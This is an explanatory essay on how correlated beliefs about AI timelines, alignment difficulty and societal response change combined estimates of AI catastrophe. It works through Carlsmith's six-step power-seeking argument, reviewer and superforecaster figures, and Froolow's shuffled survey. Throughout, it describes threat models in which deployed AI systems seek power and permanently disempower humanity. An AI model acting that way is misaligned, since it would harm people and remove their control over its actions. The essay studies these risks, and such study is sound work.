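# Correlated beliefs about AI timelines, alignment difficulty and catastrophe in expert risk estimates

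## Why links between uncertain quantities change a combined risk estimate

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. No such event has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. The available figures are elicited estimates, meaning probabilities obtained by asking people for their judgment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists public statements that range from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky).

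Some people estimate the overall risk of catastrophe directly. Others break it into separate judgments, and four tend to recur. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Alignment difficulty is how much work it takes to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Societal response is what governments, companies and the public do to reduce the danger once they see it. They may be alerted by a warning shot, which is a visible harm or near miss caused by AI that stops short of catastrophe but could change how people act.

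These judgments affect one another. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a fast takeoff, in which capability jumps rapidly, leaves the world less time to learn from early failures and make corrections. A contributor to *against a general factor of doom*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, links takeoff speed to timelines, arguing that if a human-level system needs a lot of training, it will arrive later and AI will approach that level more gradually. The direction of a link can be hard to judge. Early arrival leaves less time to prepare, but the essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that it would probably also keep the leading developers few and mostly Western, which limits how far powerful models spread.

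A risk estimate needs to define its outcome as carefully as the steps leading to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization that some people survive, and permanent disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably but have no meaningful say over where civilization goes. These outcomes can overlap, but their probabilities are not interchangeable, so answers to a survey question about extinction cannot supply a missing probability in an estimate of disempowerment.

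### Multiplying and adding

The rule for combining steps that must all happen is the chain rule of probability. For two events it reads:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. With more events, each new factor assumes everything before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of events, each conditional on the events before it, gives the exact probability that all of them occur. This holds even when the events are dependent, meaning that learning about one should change your probability for another. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, later revised to above 10%, comes from multiplying six conditional probabilities of this kind.

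Forecasters can assume independence by mistake when they use an unconditional probability where a conditional one is needed. Suppose a forecaster thinks the societal response has a 50% chance of failing overall, but a 70% chance if alignment has already failed. The probability that both fail is the probability that alignment fails multiplied by 70%, not 50%. Raising the 70% further to account for correlation would be the opposite mistake, because it would count the same link twice.

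Dates and speeds are not yes-or-no events, and for them the useful identity is the law of total probability:

P(C) = sum over t of P(C | t) × P(t)

Here C is catastrophe, and t runs over a set of mutually exclusive cases, such as arrival dates, that cover every possibility. The total risk is the sum of the risks in each case, weighted by how probable each case is. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to arrival by 2035, with a 30% risk of catastrophe in that case, and 60% to arrival later or never, with a 10% risk. The total is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1, which is 18%. If new evidence moves the forecaster to 80% on early arrival, the total rises to 26%. Had the risk been 18% whatever the date, the same evidence would not have changed the total, because timelines affect it only through their link with the risk.

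A full estimate uses the chain rule to calculate the probability of each combination of date, speed, difficulty and response. It then uses the law of total probability, multiplying each probability by the risk in that combination and adding the results. The cases can also be whole worldviews, which are coherent sets of beliefs about AI that imply their own answer to every question. The combined estimate is then a mixture, an average of the risk under each worldview, weighted by the credence in that worldview.

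### Two failures

In this example, two events each have a probability of 50%. The first is that alignment fails, meaning developers release a powerful system that does not pursue what they intended. The second is that the response fails, meaning society does not contain dangerous AI when it needs to.

Suppose first that catastrophe needs both failures, and that each has a 50% probability. With those probabilities fixed, the risk of catastrophe is 25% if the failures are independent, 50% if they always coincide, and zero if they never do. Sienicki and Sienicki write that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a disaster and recovering from one, which is a reason to expect some overlap in practice.

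Now suppose that either failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, a society that cannot respond might suffer one through the misuse of a perfectly aligned system. The formula becomes P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and the order of the results reverses.

| | Independent | Always coincide | Never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs both failures | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Either failure suffices | 75% | 50% | 100% |

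Each percentage point of overlap that a positive correlation adds to the top row, where catastrophe requires both failures, is subtracted from the bottom row, where either failure is enough. The risk in the bottom row falls because survival there requires avoiding both failures, and a positive correlation makes successes coincide as well as failures. The direction of the error from ignoring a correlation therefore depends on how the failures combine.

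Safety engineers draw this as a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes through AND gates and OR gates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a study led by the organization SaferAI, adapt the method to AI. Real estimates often contain both kinds of gate. Growiec and Prettner's formula does:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

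In this formula, p1 is the probability that transformative AI arrives, defined as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Given arrival, p2 is the probability that AI takes over the main decisions, and p3 is the probability that its goals are misaligned when it does. p4 is the probability that a system which starts out aligned cannot correct its goals when they later prove wrong. Catastrophe requires arrival, takeover, and either misalignment at takeover or a later failure to correct the goals. If each probability is 50%, the combined risk is about 19%.

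Now suppose, as an invented link, that half of all such systems would be misaligned and that the same half would be uncorrectable. Every aligned system is then correctable, so p4 is zero and the total drops to 12.5%. A forecaster who had used the overall figure of 50% for p4 would have overstated the risk by half. In this part of the formula, believing that bad properties go together lowers the risk estimate.

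### Three things called correlation

Strictly, correlation measures dependence between two quantities, but people discussing AI risk use the word for three situations that need different treatment.

Dependence between events comes from how the world works. One failure may cause another, or both may have a common cause. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of essential institutions that all rely on the same models, infrastructure or decision pipelines, so a fault in one is likely to be present in many. The two-failure table shows this kind of dependence.

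Dependence between uncertain parameters concerns what one person knows. Reactor safety analysts have a name for it, state-of-knowledge correlation, and Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, lists it separately from common-cause failures. Picture two pumps of the same model. Once you fix the true failure rate, they may break down quite independently. But engineers estimate both rates from one pool of data, and if the pool makes pumps look too reliable, it does so for both at once. The effect on a product follows from an identity:

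E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + cov(X, Y)

E[X] is the average of X over all the values the person thinks it might have. The covariance, cov(X, Y), is positive when X and Y tend to be above their averages together, and negative when one tends to be above its average when the other is below. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the covariance is zero.

In a simple example, catastrophe requires both that alignment fails, with chance X, and that the response fails, with chance Y. A forecaster is unsure how competent the relevant institutions are. If they are competent, X and Y are both 10%, and if they are not, both are 90%. The forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely, so X and Y each average 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. But the chance of catastrophe is 1% in the first case and 81% in the second, so the correct estimate is 41%, the average of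 the two. The 16-point difference is the covariance of X and Y. If X were instead 90% when Y was 10%, and 10% when Y was 90%, the correct estimate would be 9%.

The chain rule also gives 41% if the forecaster conditions properly. Learning that alignment has failed makes it 90% likely that the institutions are bad, which raises the chance of a failed response from 50% to 82%. Multiplying 82% by the 50% chance that alignment fails gives 41%. A true conditional probability already includes the correlation between the parameters, but forecasters have to make that update in their heads and can easily leave it out.

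The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires analysts in its guidance on uncertainty to correlate the uncertainties of event probabilities that rest on the same data. Choi notes that ignoring the correlation makes the estimate of average risk too low, though in many reactor studies the difference has been very small. It stays small because a reactor's total risk has many diverse contributors and because data from the individual plant replace some of the shared data. An estimate of AI catastrophe has only a handful of factors, each uncertain across much of the range from 0 to 1, and no operating record to draw on, so there is much less reason to expect the correction to be negligible.

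The remaining sense is correlation between different people's answers. In a panel of two, one member might give 90% for each of the two failures and the other 10% for each, with both treating the failures as independent. Multiplying each person's probabilities and then averaging the results gives 41%, while averaging across people first and then multiplying gives 25%. The arithmetic is the same as for the single forecaster, but the covariance now describes a disagreement between people. That disagreement could come from evidence that only one of them has, or from a general picture of AI that shapes every answer a person gives. The LessWrong discussion describes one such picture, in which current research leads to human-level AI by default and with little warning. Someone who accepts it will tend to expect AI to arrive early, take off fast and be hard to align.

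A panel's estimates can also be averaged in different ways. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the members' odds together and takes the nth root for n members, which gives extreme answers more influence than a simple average does. For the two members' final figures of 81% and 1%, it yields about 17%, while the simple average yields 41%. The choice between the two methods depends on what the members' disagreement is evidence of, not on any fact about AI.

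### Where the inputs come from

These estimates are also used outside research. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all mentioned figures of roughly 10–25% in interviews. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model systemic risks. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which regulators compare a developer's modeled risk with a preset tolerance threshold before certifying an AI model for deployment. Under such a system, an assumption about dependence could determine whether a model is certified. Touzet and colleagues also find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between the probabilities of different events.

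Bayesian networks and copulas can both include links between uncertain quantities in a risk estimate. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows between events carry conditional probabilities. A copula is a function that describes how quantities move together, separately from how each behaves alone. With either method, someone has to specify the links, which takes a good deal of extra work. Describing four yes-or-no judgments takes four probabilities if they are independent and fifteen if every link is allowed for.

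The inputs often come from different people who were estimating different things. Growiec and Prettner cite several dates for the arrival of transformative AI: 2027 from two published forecasts, 2032 from the forecasting site Metaculus, 2033 and 2040 from two models, and 2047 from a survey of AI researchers. In that survey, the research group AI Impacts asked instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the four probabilities in their own formula, so they chose illustrative values that roughly reproduce well-known people's total risk estimates.

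Very different beliefs can produce nearly the same total. Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives about 19%. Treating arrival as certain, with a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance that an aligned system cannot be corrected, gives about 20%. Readers therefore cannot infer the conditional beliefs from the total alone. Someone who takes a date from one source and a risk given arrival from another may combine the short timeline of a person who expects a fast takeoff with the modest risk estimate of a person who expects a slow one, and get a total that neither would accept.

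## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, wanted to set out the main argument for worrying about AI so that people could dispute it step by step. The argument concerns power-seeking. A capable system that plans ahead may have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with most objectives. The argument covers only what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

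Six things must then happen by 2070. The probabilities are from 2021, and each one assumes that all the earlier steps have come true.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
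| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilization | 95% | 5.1% |

The total of about 5% allows for a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. If someone can, the probabilities of the other five steps multiply to about 8%.

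Conditioning on the earlier steps affects the individual probabilities. Carlsmith puts step 4 as high as 65% because, if the incentives are strong and safe systems are much harder to build, somebody is probably building unsafe systems that are tempting to release. In a shorter version of the argument that omits the incentives step, the probability for step 3 drops from 40% to 35%, since a system that people have little incentive to build is less likely to look attractive to deploy.

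Respondents can still treat the steps as independent by failing to condition on the earlier ones, and analysts can do so by giving each step a range of uncertainty and varying the ranges separately. Carlsmith warns of the first problem, and of a general reluctance to give very high probabilities, which lowers the final estimate as steps are added. The shorter version, with three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%, which is a partial check on both problems. Carlsmith admits that the check is weak, because someone used to thinking in six steps will tend to choose three numbers that match the six-step result.

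With low values for the six inputs, Carlsmith's total is about 1%, and with high values it is about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to above 10%, without publishing new values for the steps. In an earlier exchange with a reviewer, Carlsmith had considered raising step 5, because a trillion dollars of AI damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than the original value implied. Raising that step alone from 40% to 80% would bring the total to about 10%.

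### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the answers of twelve reviewers, some of them added after it was first published. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to above 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

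The sceptics doubted different steps. The philosopher David Wallace gave only 10% to step 1, the researcher Ben Garfinkel 15% to step 3, an anonymous software engineer 10% to step 4, and Leopold Aschenbrenner 20% to step 5. The Analytica model, a 2023 reworking of the argument described below, gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%. That figure looks like a product of the medians at each step, and is probably not the view of a typical reviewer. For the nine reviewers who gave a number for every step, multiplying the six medians gives just under 10%, while multiplying each person's own answers and then taking the median gives 3.5%. The first result is higher because taking the median at each step discards the low answer on which each sceptic's total depends.

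Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same steps to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They answered alone at first, then debated and revised their forecasts as a team. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports their final medians: 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The first three are higher than Carlsmith's and the last three lower. By step 4 the two sets have nearly met, with a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure against Carlsmith's 14%. What divides them is mostly what happens next. The superforecasters thought it 5% likely that such a failure would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, and Carlsmith thought it 40% likely. (They also differ on whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics.)

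Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the individual steps gives about 0.2%, but their median for the whole scenario was 1%. Some of them may have failed to condition on the earlier steps, a risk described in the survey, but the gap does not prove this. The medians for different steps can come from different people, so their product need not match anyone's view. Multiplying the reviewers' medians gave a figure that was too high.

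The superforecasters also answered differently worded questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, half their figure for APS systems, and a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI did arrive by 2070. The 6% is consistent with the 1% because it is conditional on AGI arriving, covers 130 more years, and includes catastrophes that do not follow Carlsmith's six steps.

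### Adding uncertainty to every step

Someone who answers 40% may be very unsure of that number. In 2023 the MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) built a version of Carlsmith's argument that accounts for this uncertainty, using Analytica, a program for probability modelling. The model can replace each of the six answers with a logit-normal distribution. It converts the probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), centres a bell curve on that value, and converts the curve back into probabilities, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. The project based the curve's width on the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers, and users can also vary it. The program then draws a value for each step independently, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times.

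Multiplying Carlsmith's six answers with no spread gives 5%. As the spread widens, the median of the products falls to about 0.75% and keeps falling, while the mean hardly changes. The pseudonymous writer Froolow had already pointed out a similar drop, using a survey of 42 people. Taken at face value, the drop would mean that we are safer when we know less about AI.

A two-step example shows why the drop occurs. If each step has a probability of 50%, the product is 25%. If each probability is instead either 10% or 90%, with equal chances and independently of the other, each still averages 50%, but the product is 81% a quarter of the time, 9% half of the time and 1% a quarter of the time. Its median is 9%, while its mean is still 25%. One low factor is enough to make the product small, so most draws are low, and the few in which every factor is high raise the mean.

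Of 100 worlds in these proportions, 25 face an 81% risk of catastrophe, 50 face a 9% risk, and 25 face a 1% risk, so we should expect catastrophe in about 25 of the 100. Someone who does not know which kind of world they live in should therefore put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. The 9% figure is only the risk in the middle world. This applies the law of total probability again, with the unknown risk level in place of the unknown arrival date.

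The median is still useful for describing opinion. If the spread represents disagreement between experts, the model implies that half of them would put the risk below 1% and about a tenth would put it above 15%. But the mean is the right figure for decisions that depend on the chance of catastrophe.

In some problems, the spread does change the answer. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord studied how likely it is that humans are alone in the galaxy, starting from a similar product of very uncertain factors. Their product is a number of civilizations, so the answer depends on how much of the distribution lies below one, and a wider spread increases that share. Carlsmith's product is already a probability, so it only needs to be averaged.

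The mean in the Analytica model drifts down slightly as the spread grows, because the project held each step's median fixed rather than its mean. The mean is otherwise stable mainly because the model draws the six values independently, which leaves out any covariance that would raise it. The model's builders write that the covariances are probably not zero, but they do not model them.

The reviewers' answers give some idea of what this leaves out. For the nine who answered every step, averaging the answers to each step and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's answers and then averaging the results gives 11.2%. Almost three-quarters of the second figure comes from two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who gave at least 65% at every step. With so few reviewers, the twofold difference is fragile. It also reflects disagreement between people, which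 may differ from how one person's uncertainties about the steps are correlated. Still, drawing each step separately from the reviewers' answers would break up Kokotajlo's and Lifland's sets of answers, which contribute most of the risk.

In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith suggested three things that might link the steps for a single forecaster: a fast takeoff, general incompetence in society, and the possibility that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, is right about things in general. The last would connect the forecaster's beliefs about the steps, even if the events themselves were unrelated. Carlsmith saw little connection in the world between how hard alignment is and how early AI arrives or how well society responds. But someone who found that Yudkowsky had been right about one of them would have reason to take the rest of the pessimistic picture more seriously.

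### When survival needs many steps

The spread in the probabilities lowers the median risk in Carlsmith's model, where catastrophe requires several things to happen, but raises it when survival requires several things to happen. In the earlier two-failure case where either failure is enough for catastrophe, survival has a 25% chance and the risk is 75%. If each probability may again be 10% or 90%, the median chance of survival falls to 9%, so the median risk rises to 91%, while the mean risk stays at 75%.

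The appendix to Carlsmith's report restates his steps as ways for things to go well and gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Any one of those ways is enough, so the calculation is the same as before. A model in which survival needs every step to go well rests on different assumptions about the world, and rewording Carlsmith's steps does not produce it.

*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky's objection to multi-step estimates, starts with the 2016 Republican primary. The statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of less than 2%. After Trump had passed four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets stood at 74%. Yudkowsky's main complaint, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's reply *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that Silver probably judged the later stages by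 the original view of Trump, even though somebody who had already won the earlier stages would have looked like a much stronger candidate.

The other complaint is that people give individual stages probabilities that are too low. According to the wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, the market price implied roughly an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. People who refuse to give probabilities that high can push the estimate for any outcome towards zero by dividing it into more stages. At 50% per stage, three stages give 12.5% and six give 1.6%.

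Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith's report and estimated the risk using both versions of its argument. The three-step version, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, gave 77%. Quick answers to all six steps gave 69%, and Soares thought both totals were too low. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, although Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%. These gaps suggest that splitting an argument into many steps lowers people's estimates, even when they are watching for this effect. But the gaps are small compared with the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, and Carlsmith's total barely changed when the argument was cut to three steps, so most of that disagreement must be about AI rather than the number of steps.

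In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several failures would be enough to cause ruin. Soares argues that avoiding it requires researchers to solve the technical problem, the teams building AGI to behave well, and the world to coordinate, although a very good technical solution might make up for failures elsewhere. Soares is pessimistic about all three, citing the US government's response to COVID-19.

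Soares accepts that these successes are correlated, since a society competent enough to achieve one is more likely to achieve the others. If there is a 10% chance that society is competent enough to clear every hurdle, the chance of survival is at least 10%, however many hurdles are on the list. Correlation therefore lowers the risk in Soares's model and raises it in Carlsmith's, as in the two-failure table of the previous section.

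Carlsmith replies that survival may not require everything on such a list. For example, people might survive even if AGI arrived early, and a mediocre research community might succeed if alignment turned out to be easy. Some outcomes do require a long chain of events, and Carlsmith notes that compressing the chain into a few steps can hide its length.

The builders of the Analytica model add that Soares's framing rules out muddling through, that is, surviving without a plan or a complete solution. Humanity has never had a clear path to full security from its earlier threats, and forecasters who demand one may be showing sleepwalk bias, a tendency to underestimate how far people will act on warnings. They grant that the framing makes more sense if many developers could each cause a catastrophe, takeoff is fast and alignment is very hard. They would treat the choice between the two framings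 as itself uncertain and compare models of both kinds. This method seems right to me, but it still requires a difficult judgment about how much weight to give each framing.

The two framings can give such different totals that the credence placed in each may matter more than any single step within them.

Leaving out possible scenarios also distorts the two kinds of model in opposite directions. Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start with the ways humanity might survive and multiply the conditional probabilities that each one fails, so missing a way of surviving makes their estimate too high. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of their paper, Grossi (2025) argues that,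 for someone with no reason to favor any outcome, the relations between these ways of surviving make the risk higher than it first appears.

Another approach replaces the chain with a tree. In *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, a team from the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research program, divides the future into mutually exclusive scenarios and estimates each one's likelihood and the chance of doom if it happens. Multiplying the two for each scenario and adding the results gives the total risk. The scenarios are not independent in the probabilistic sense, though the team calls them that, because if one happens the others do not. The calculation is valid without independence, provided the scenarios cover every possible future, including the ones in which people muddle through.

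## One survey of 42 people, multiplied in two ways

Only nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a number for every step, too few to determine how much correlations between one person's answers matter. Froolow collected a larger set of answers for *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built. Froolow argued that treating uncertainty properly lowers the best estimate to 1.6%, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

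The essay, entered under the name Alex Bates, won a $25,000 third prize in a later Open Philanthropy contest. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautions that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Readers who commented on the essay objected both to how Froolow combined the six answers and to how Froolow averaged the results.

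### The survey

Froolow recruited 42 people through the blog Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey's six questions adapt Carlsmith's steps to the Future Fund's question. They assume AGI has been invented and set no 2070 deadline. They also add a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately use AGI to cause, because the Future Fund's question was about systems out of control.

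| Step (each assumes the ones above it) | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real-world tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI encounters inputs through which it could do great harm | 85.1% | 85.9% |
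| The problem grows until AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Overall risk, asked directly** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The experts were more worried, mostly because they doubted that people could contain a misbehaving system. Froolow suspects a selection effect, since people who find AI alarming are more likely to become experts on it. The survey also allowed a rough check on whether beliefs about timelines and risk are correlated. Ten respondents expected AGI in 2070 or later, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other respondents. But with only ten people in one group, the check could have detected only a large difference.

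The averages in the table are geometric means of odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. For n answers, the rule is:

O = (O1 × O2 × … × On)^(1/n), and then p = O/(1 + O)

Froolow chose this rule because a simple average treats 99% and 99.99% as almost the same answer, although the remaining probability falls from 1% to 0.01%. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the simple average is 83%, while the geometric mean of odds is 99%. The rule fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%, so Froolow changed those answers to 1% and 99%.

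### Shuffled and unshuffled answers

Multiplying six averages hides the disagreement behind each of them. To include that disagreement, Froolow used the method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to estimate the number of alien civilizations. For each of the six questions, a program picks a respondent at random and takes that person's answer, then multiplies the six answers to get one synthetic estimate. Of the 5,000 estimates Froolow generated this way, about half were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 gave the headline figure of 1.6%.

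This procedure assumes that the answers are independent. Drawing a low answer to one question does not make a low answer to the next more likely, so any tendency for the same people to be optimistic throughout is lost. This problem remains even though the questions ask for conditional probabilities. A pessimist who gives 90% to disempowerment is thinking of the kind of AGI described in their earlier answers, but shuffling can combine that 90% with the earlier answers of someone who imagined a much less dangerous AGI.

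A commenter proposed a simple test, which was to multiply each person's own six answers and compare the results with the synthetic ones. If people's answers to different questions were unrelated, the two sets of products should have roughly the same distribution. Froolow ran the numbers:

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Shuffled answers | 9.6% | 1.6% |

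Shuffling and replacing the mean with the geometric mean of odds together lower the estimate roughly elevenfold, from 17.3% to 1.6%. Shuffling, which assumes independence, cuts the mean nearly in half. Changing the average has a much larger effect, dividing the shuffled figure by six and the unshuffled one by more than seven.

Missing answers make the comparison slightly less exact. When someone skipped a question, the shuffling program could use other people's answers to it. Multiplying only the person's own answers means either leaving the question out, which has the same effect as an answer of 100%, or excluding the person. If Froolow's spreadsheet left such questions out, the 17.3% is somewhat too high and the effect of shuffling is somewhat smaller than it looks.

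Froolow describes the change as a fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, but the 18.7% is a poor starting point. It is the product of six geometric means of odds. Multiplying the simple averages for the six questions gives 9.7%, which matches the mean of the shuffled estimates, as it should when the draws are independent. Using the geometric mean of odds therefore raised the figure when Froolow averaged the answers to each question, and lowered it when Froolow averaged the products. The 18.7% is close to the unshuffled mean of 17.3% only by coincidence.

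There is also a mathematical reason why shuffling hardly changes the right-hand column. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the average of a sum does not depend on which answers are multiplied together. The geometric mean of the *probabilities* is therefore the same with or without shuffling, apart from missing answers and sampling noise. Small probabilities are nearly equal to their odds, so the geometric mean of odds also changes little, and most of that change comes from the few people with very high totals. Anyone looking only at this average would conclude that correlation is unimportant, even if it were strong.

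### Aida and Bjorn

Another commenter explained the independence problem with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives 10% to each of six stages, and Bjorn gives 99% to each. Multiplying the stages gives an overall probability of one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should average these overall probabilities, which gives 47%.

Suppose instead that we mix their answers separately at each stage. The average answer is 54.5%, and the mean of the products is 0.545^6, or about 2.6%. This assumes that a separate coin toss decides who is right at each stage, so Aida is probably right about some stages and Bjorn about the others. There is only one chance in 64 that Bjorn's answer comes up at every stage.

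The 0.4% that the commenter contrasted with the 47% is the geometric mean of odds of the two totals, so it shows the effect of the averaging rule, not the effect of mixing the stages. Mixing the stages and then taking the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.1%.

The chain rule shows why 47% is right for someone who trusts Aida and Bjorn equally. The first stage has a probability of 54.5%. If it happens, Bjorn, who expected it, becomes about ten times as likely to be right as Aida, who gave it one chance in ten, so the probability of the second stage rises to 91%. If the stages keep happening, the probability rises to 98% for the third and about 99% for each of the rest. Multiplying these six conditional probabilities gives 47%. Mixing the stages independently keeps the probability at 54.5% every time, as though the earlier stages were no evidence about whom to believe.

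Froolow replied that 0.4% was a better summary of what Aida and Bjorn know, because the average of 47% would barely change if Aida had said 1% instead of one in a million. It would barely change, but an average should behave that way when the decision is about catastrophe. If Bjorn has an even chance of being right, the risk is at least 47%, however confident Aida is. The 0.4% makes sense only if we treat the two totals as noisy readings of the same evidence rather than rival accounts of the world.

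### Which average to use

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in judging the contest, argued that the geometric mean does not give fair betting odds. If one coin lands heads 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and a fair coin toss decides which one you toss, the chance of heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails.

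Froolow had averaged odds, not probabilities, and the geometric mean of odds does give 50% here, but only because the example is symmetrical. In another example from the same exchange, you win if a fair coin and a second coin both land heads, and the second coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 2% or 98%. Your probability of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose has an expected profit of $5 at 25%, but you would turn it down at 9%.

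The synthetic estimates fail a similar check. In 7.6% of them, the risk was above 35%. If there really is a 7.6% chance that we live in a world with that much risk, such worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total probability of catastrophe. A commenter pointed out that this exceeds the headline figure of 1.6%.

There is still a serious case for the geometric mean of odds. In a comment on Schukraft's announcement, Jaime Sevilla said that, by two standard measures of accuracy, it has performed best in practice at combining forecasts of complex events, and saw no clear reason to treat AI risk differently. But Sevilla has also recommended the simple mean for combining models whose assumptions contradict one another, which seems closer to the case of Aida and Bjorn.

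Sevilla called Froolow's independence assumption the core problem and said the essay should have combined each forecaster's total. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, came to agree that the independence assumption was the greater error. Zach Stein-Perlman objected to the averaging instead and thought the headline figure should have been 9.7%. The averaging had the larger effect on the number. Fixing it alone gives just under 10%, while fixing only the independence assumption gives 2.3%. Fixing both gives 17.3%, close to the Future Fund's original 15%.

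Sevilla's proposal doesn't specify which total to use for each forecaster. Respondents also stated their overall risk directly, and the geometric mean of odds of those answers is 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from multiplying each person's own steps. Neither figure involves shuffling and both use the same average, so those factors can't explain the gap. It may arise partly because multiplying steps can produce totals far lower than people would state directly. Six answers of 10% multiply to one in a million, whereas a direct answer of 0% was counted as 1%. People may also have given individual steps probabilities that were too low, the problem Yudkowsky described.

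The extreme answers had a large influence on the result. When a commenter asked about outliers, Froolow removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question and repeated the shuffling. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on exactly how low the lowest answers were, and people are not good at telling one chance in a hundred from one in a thousand.

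### Froolow's defence of independence

Froolow called the Aida and Bjorn objection the strongest argument against the method as applied to AI. Froolow had already conceded the general point in the essay, writing that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the first AGI turned out to be a digital copy of a human brain, alignment might be easy, because the machine would already have human values. The answers about how AGI arrives and how hard it is to align would then have to be sampled together. Froolow had tried to add this correlation to the model and concluded that the task needed a better statistician.

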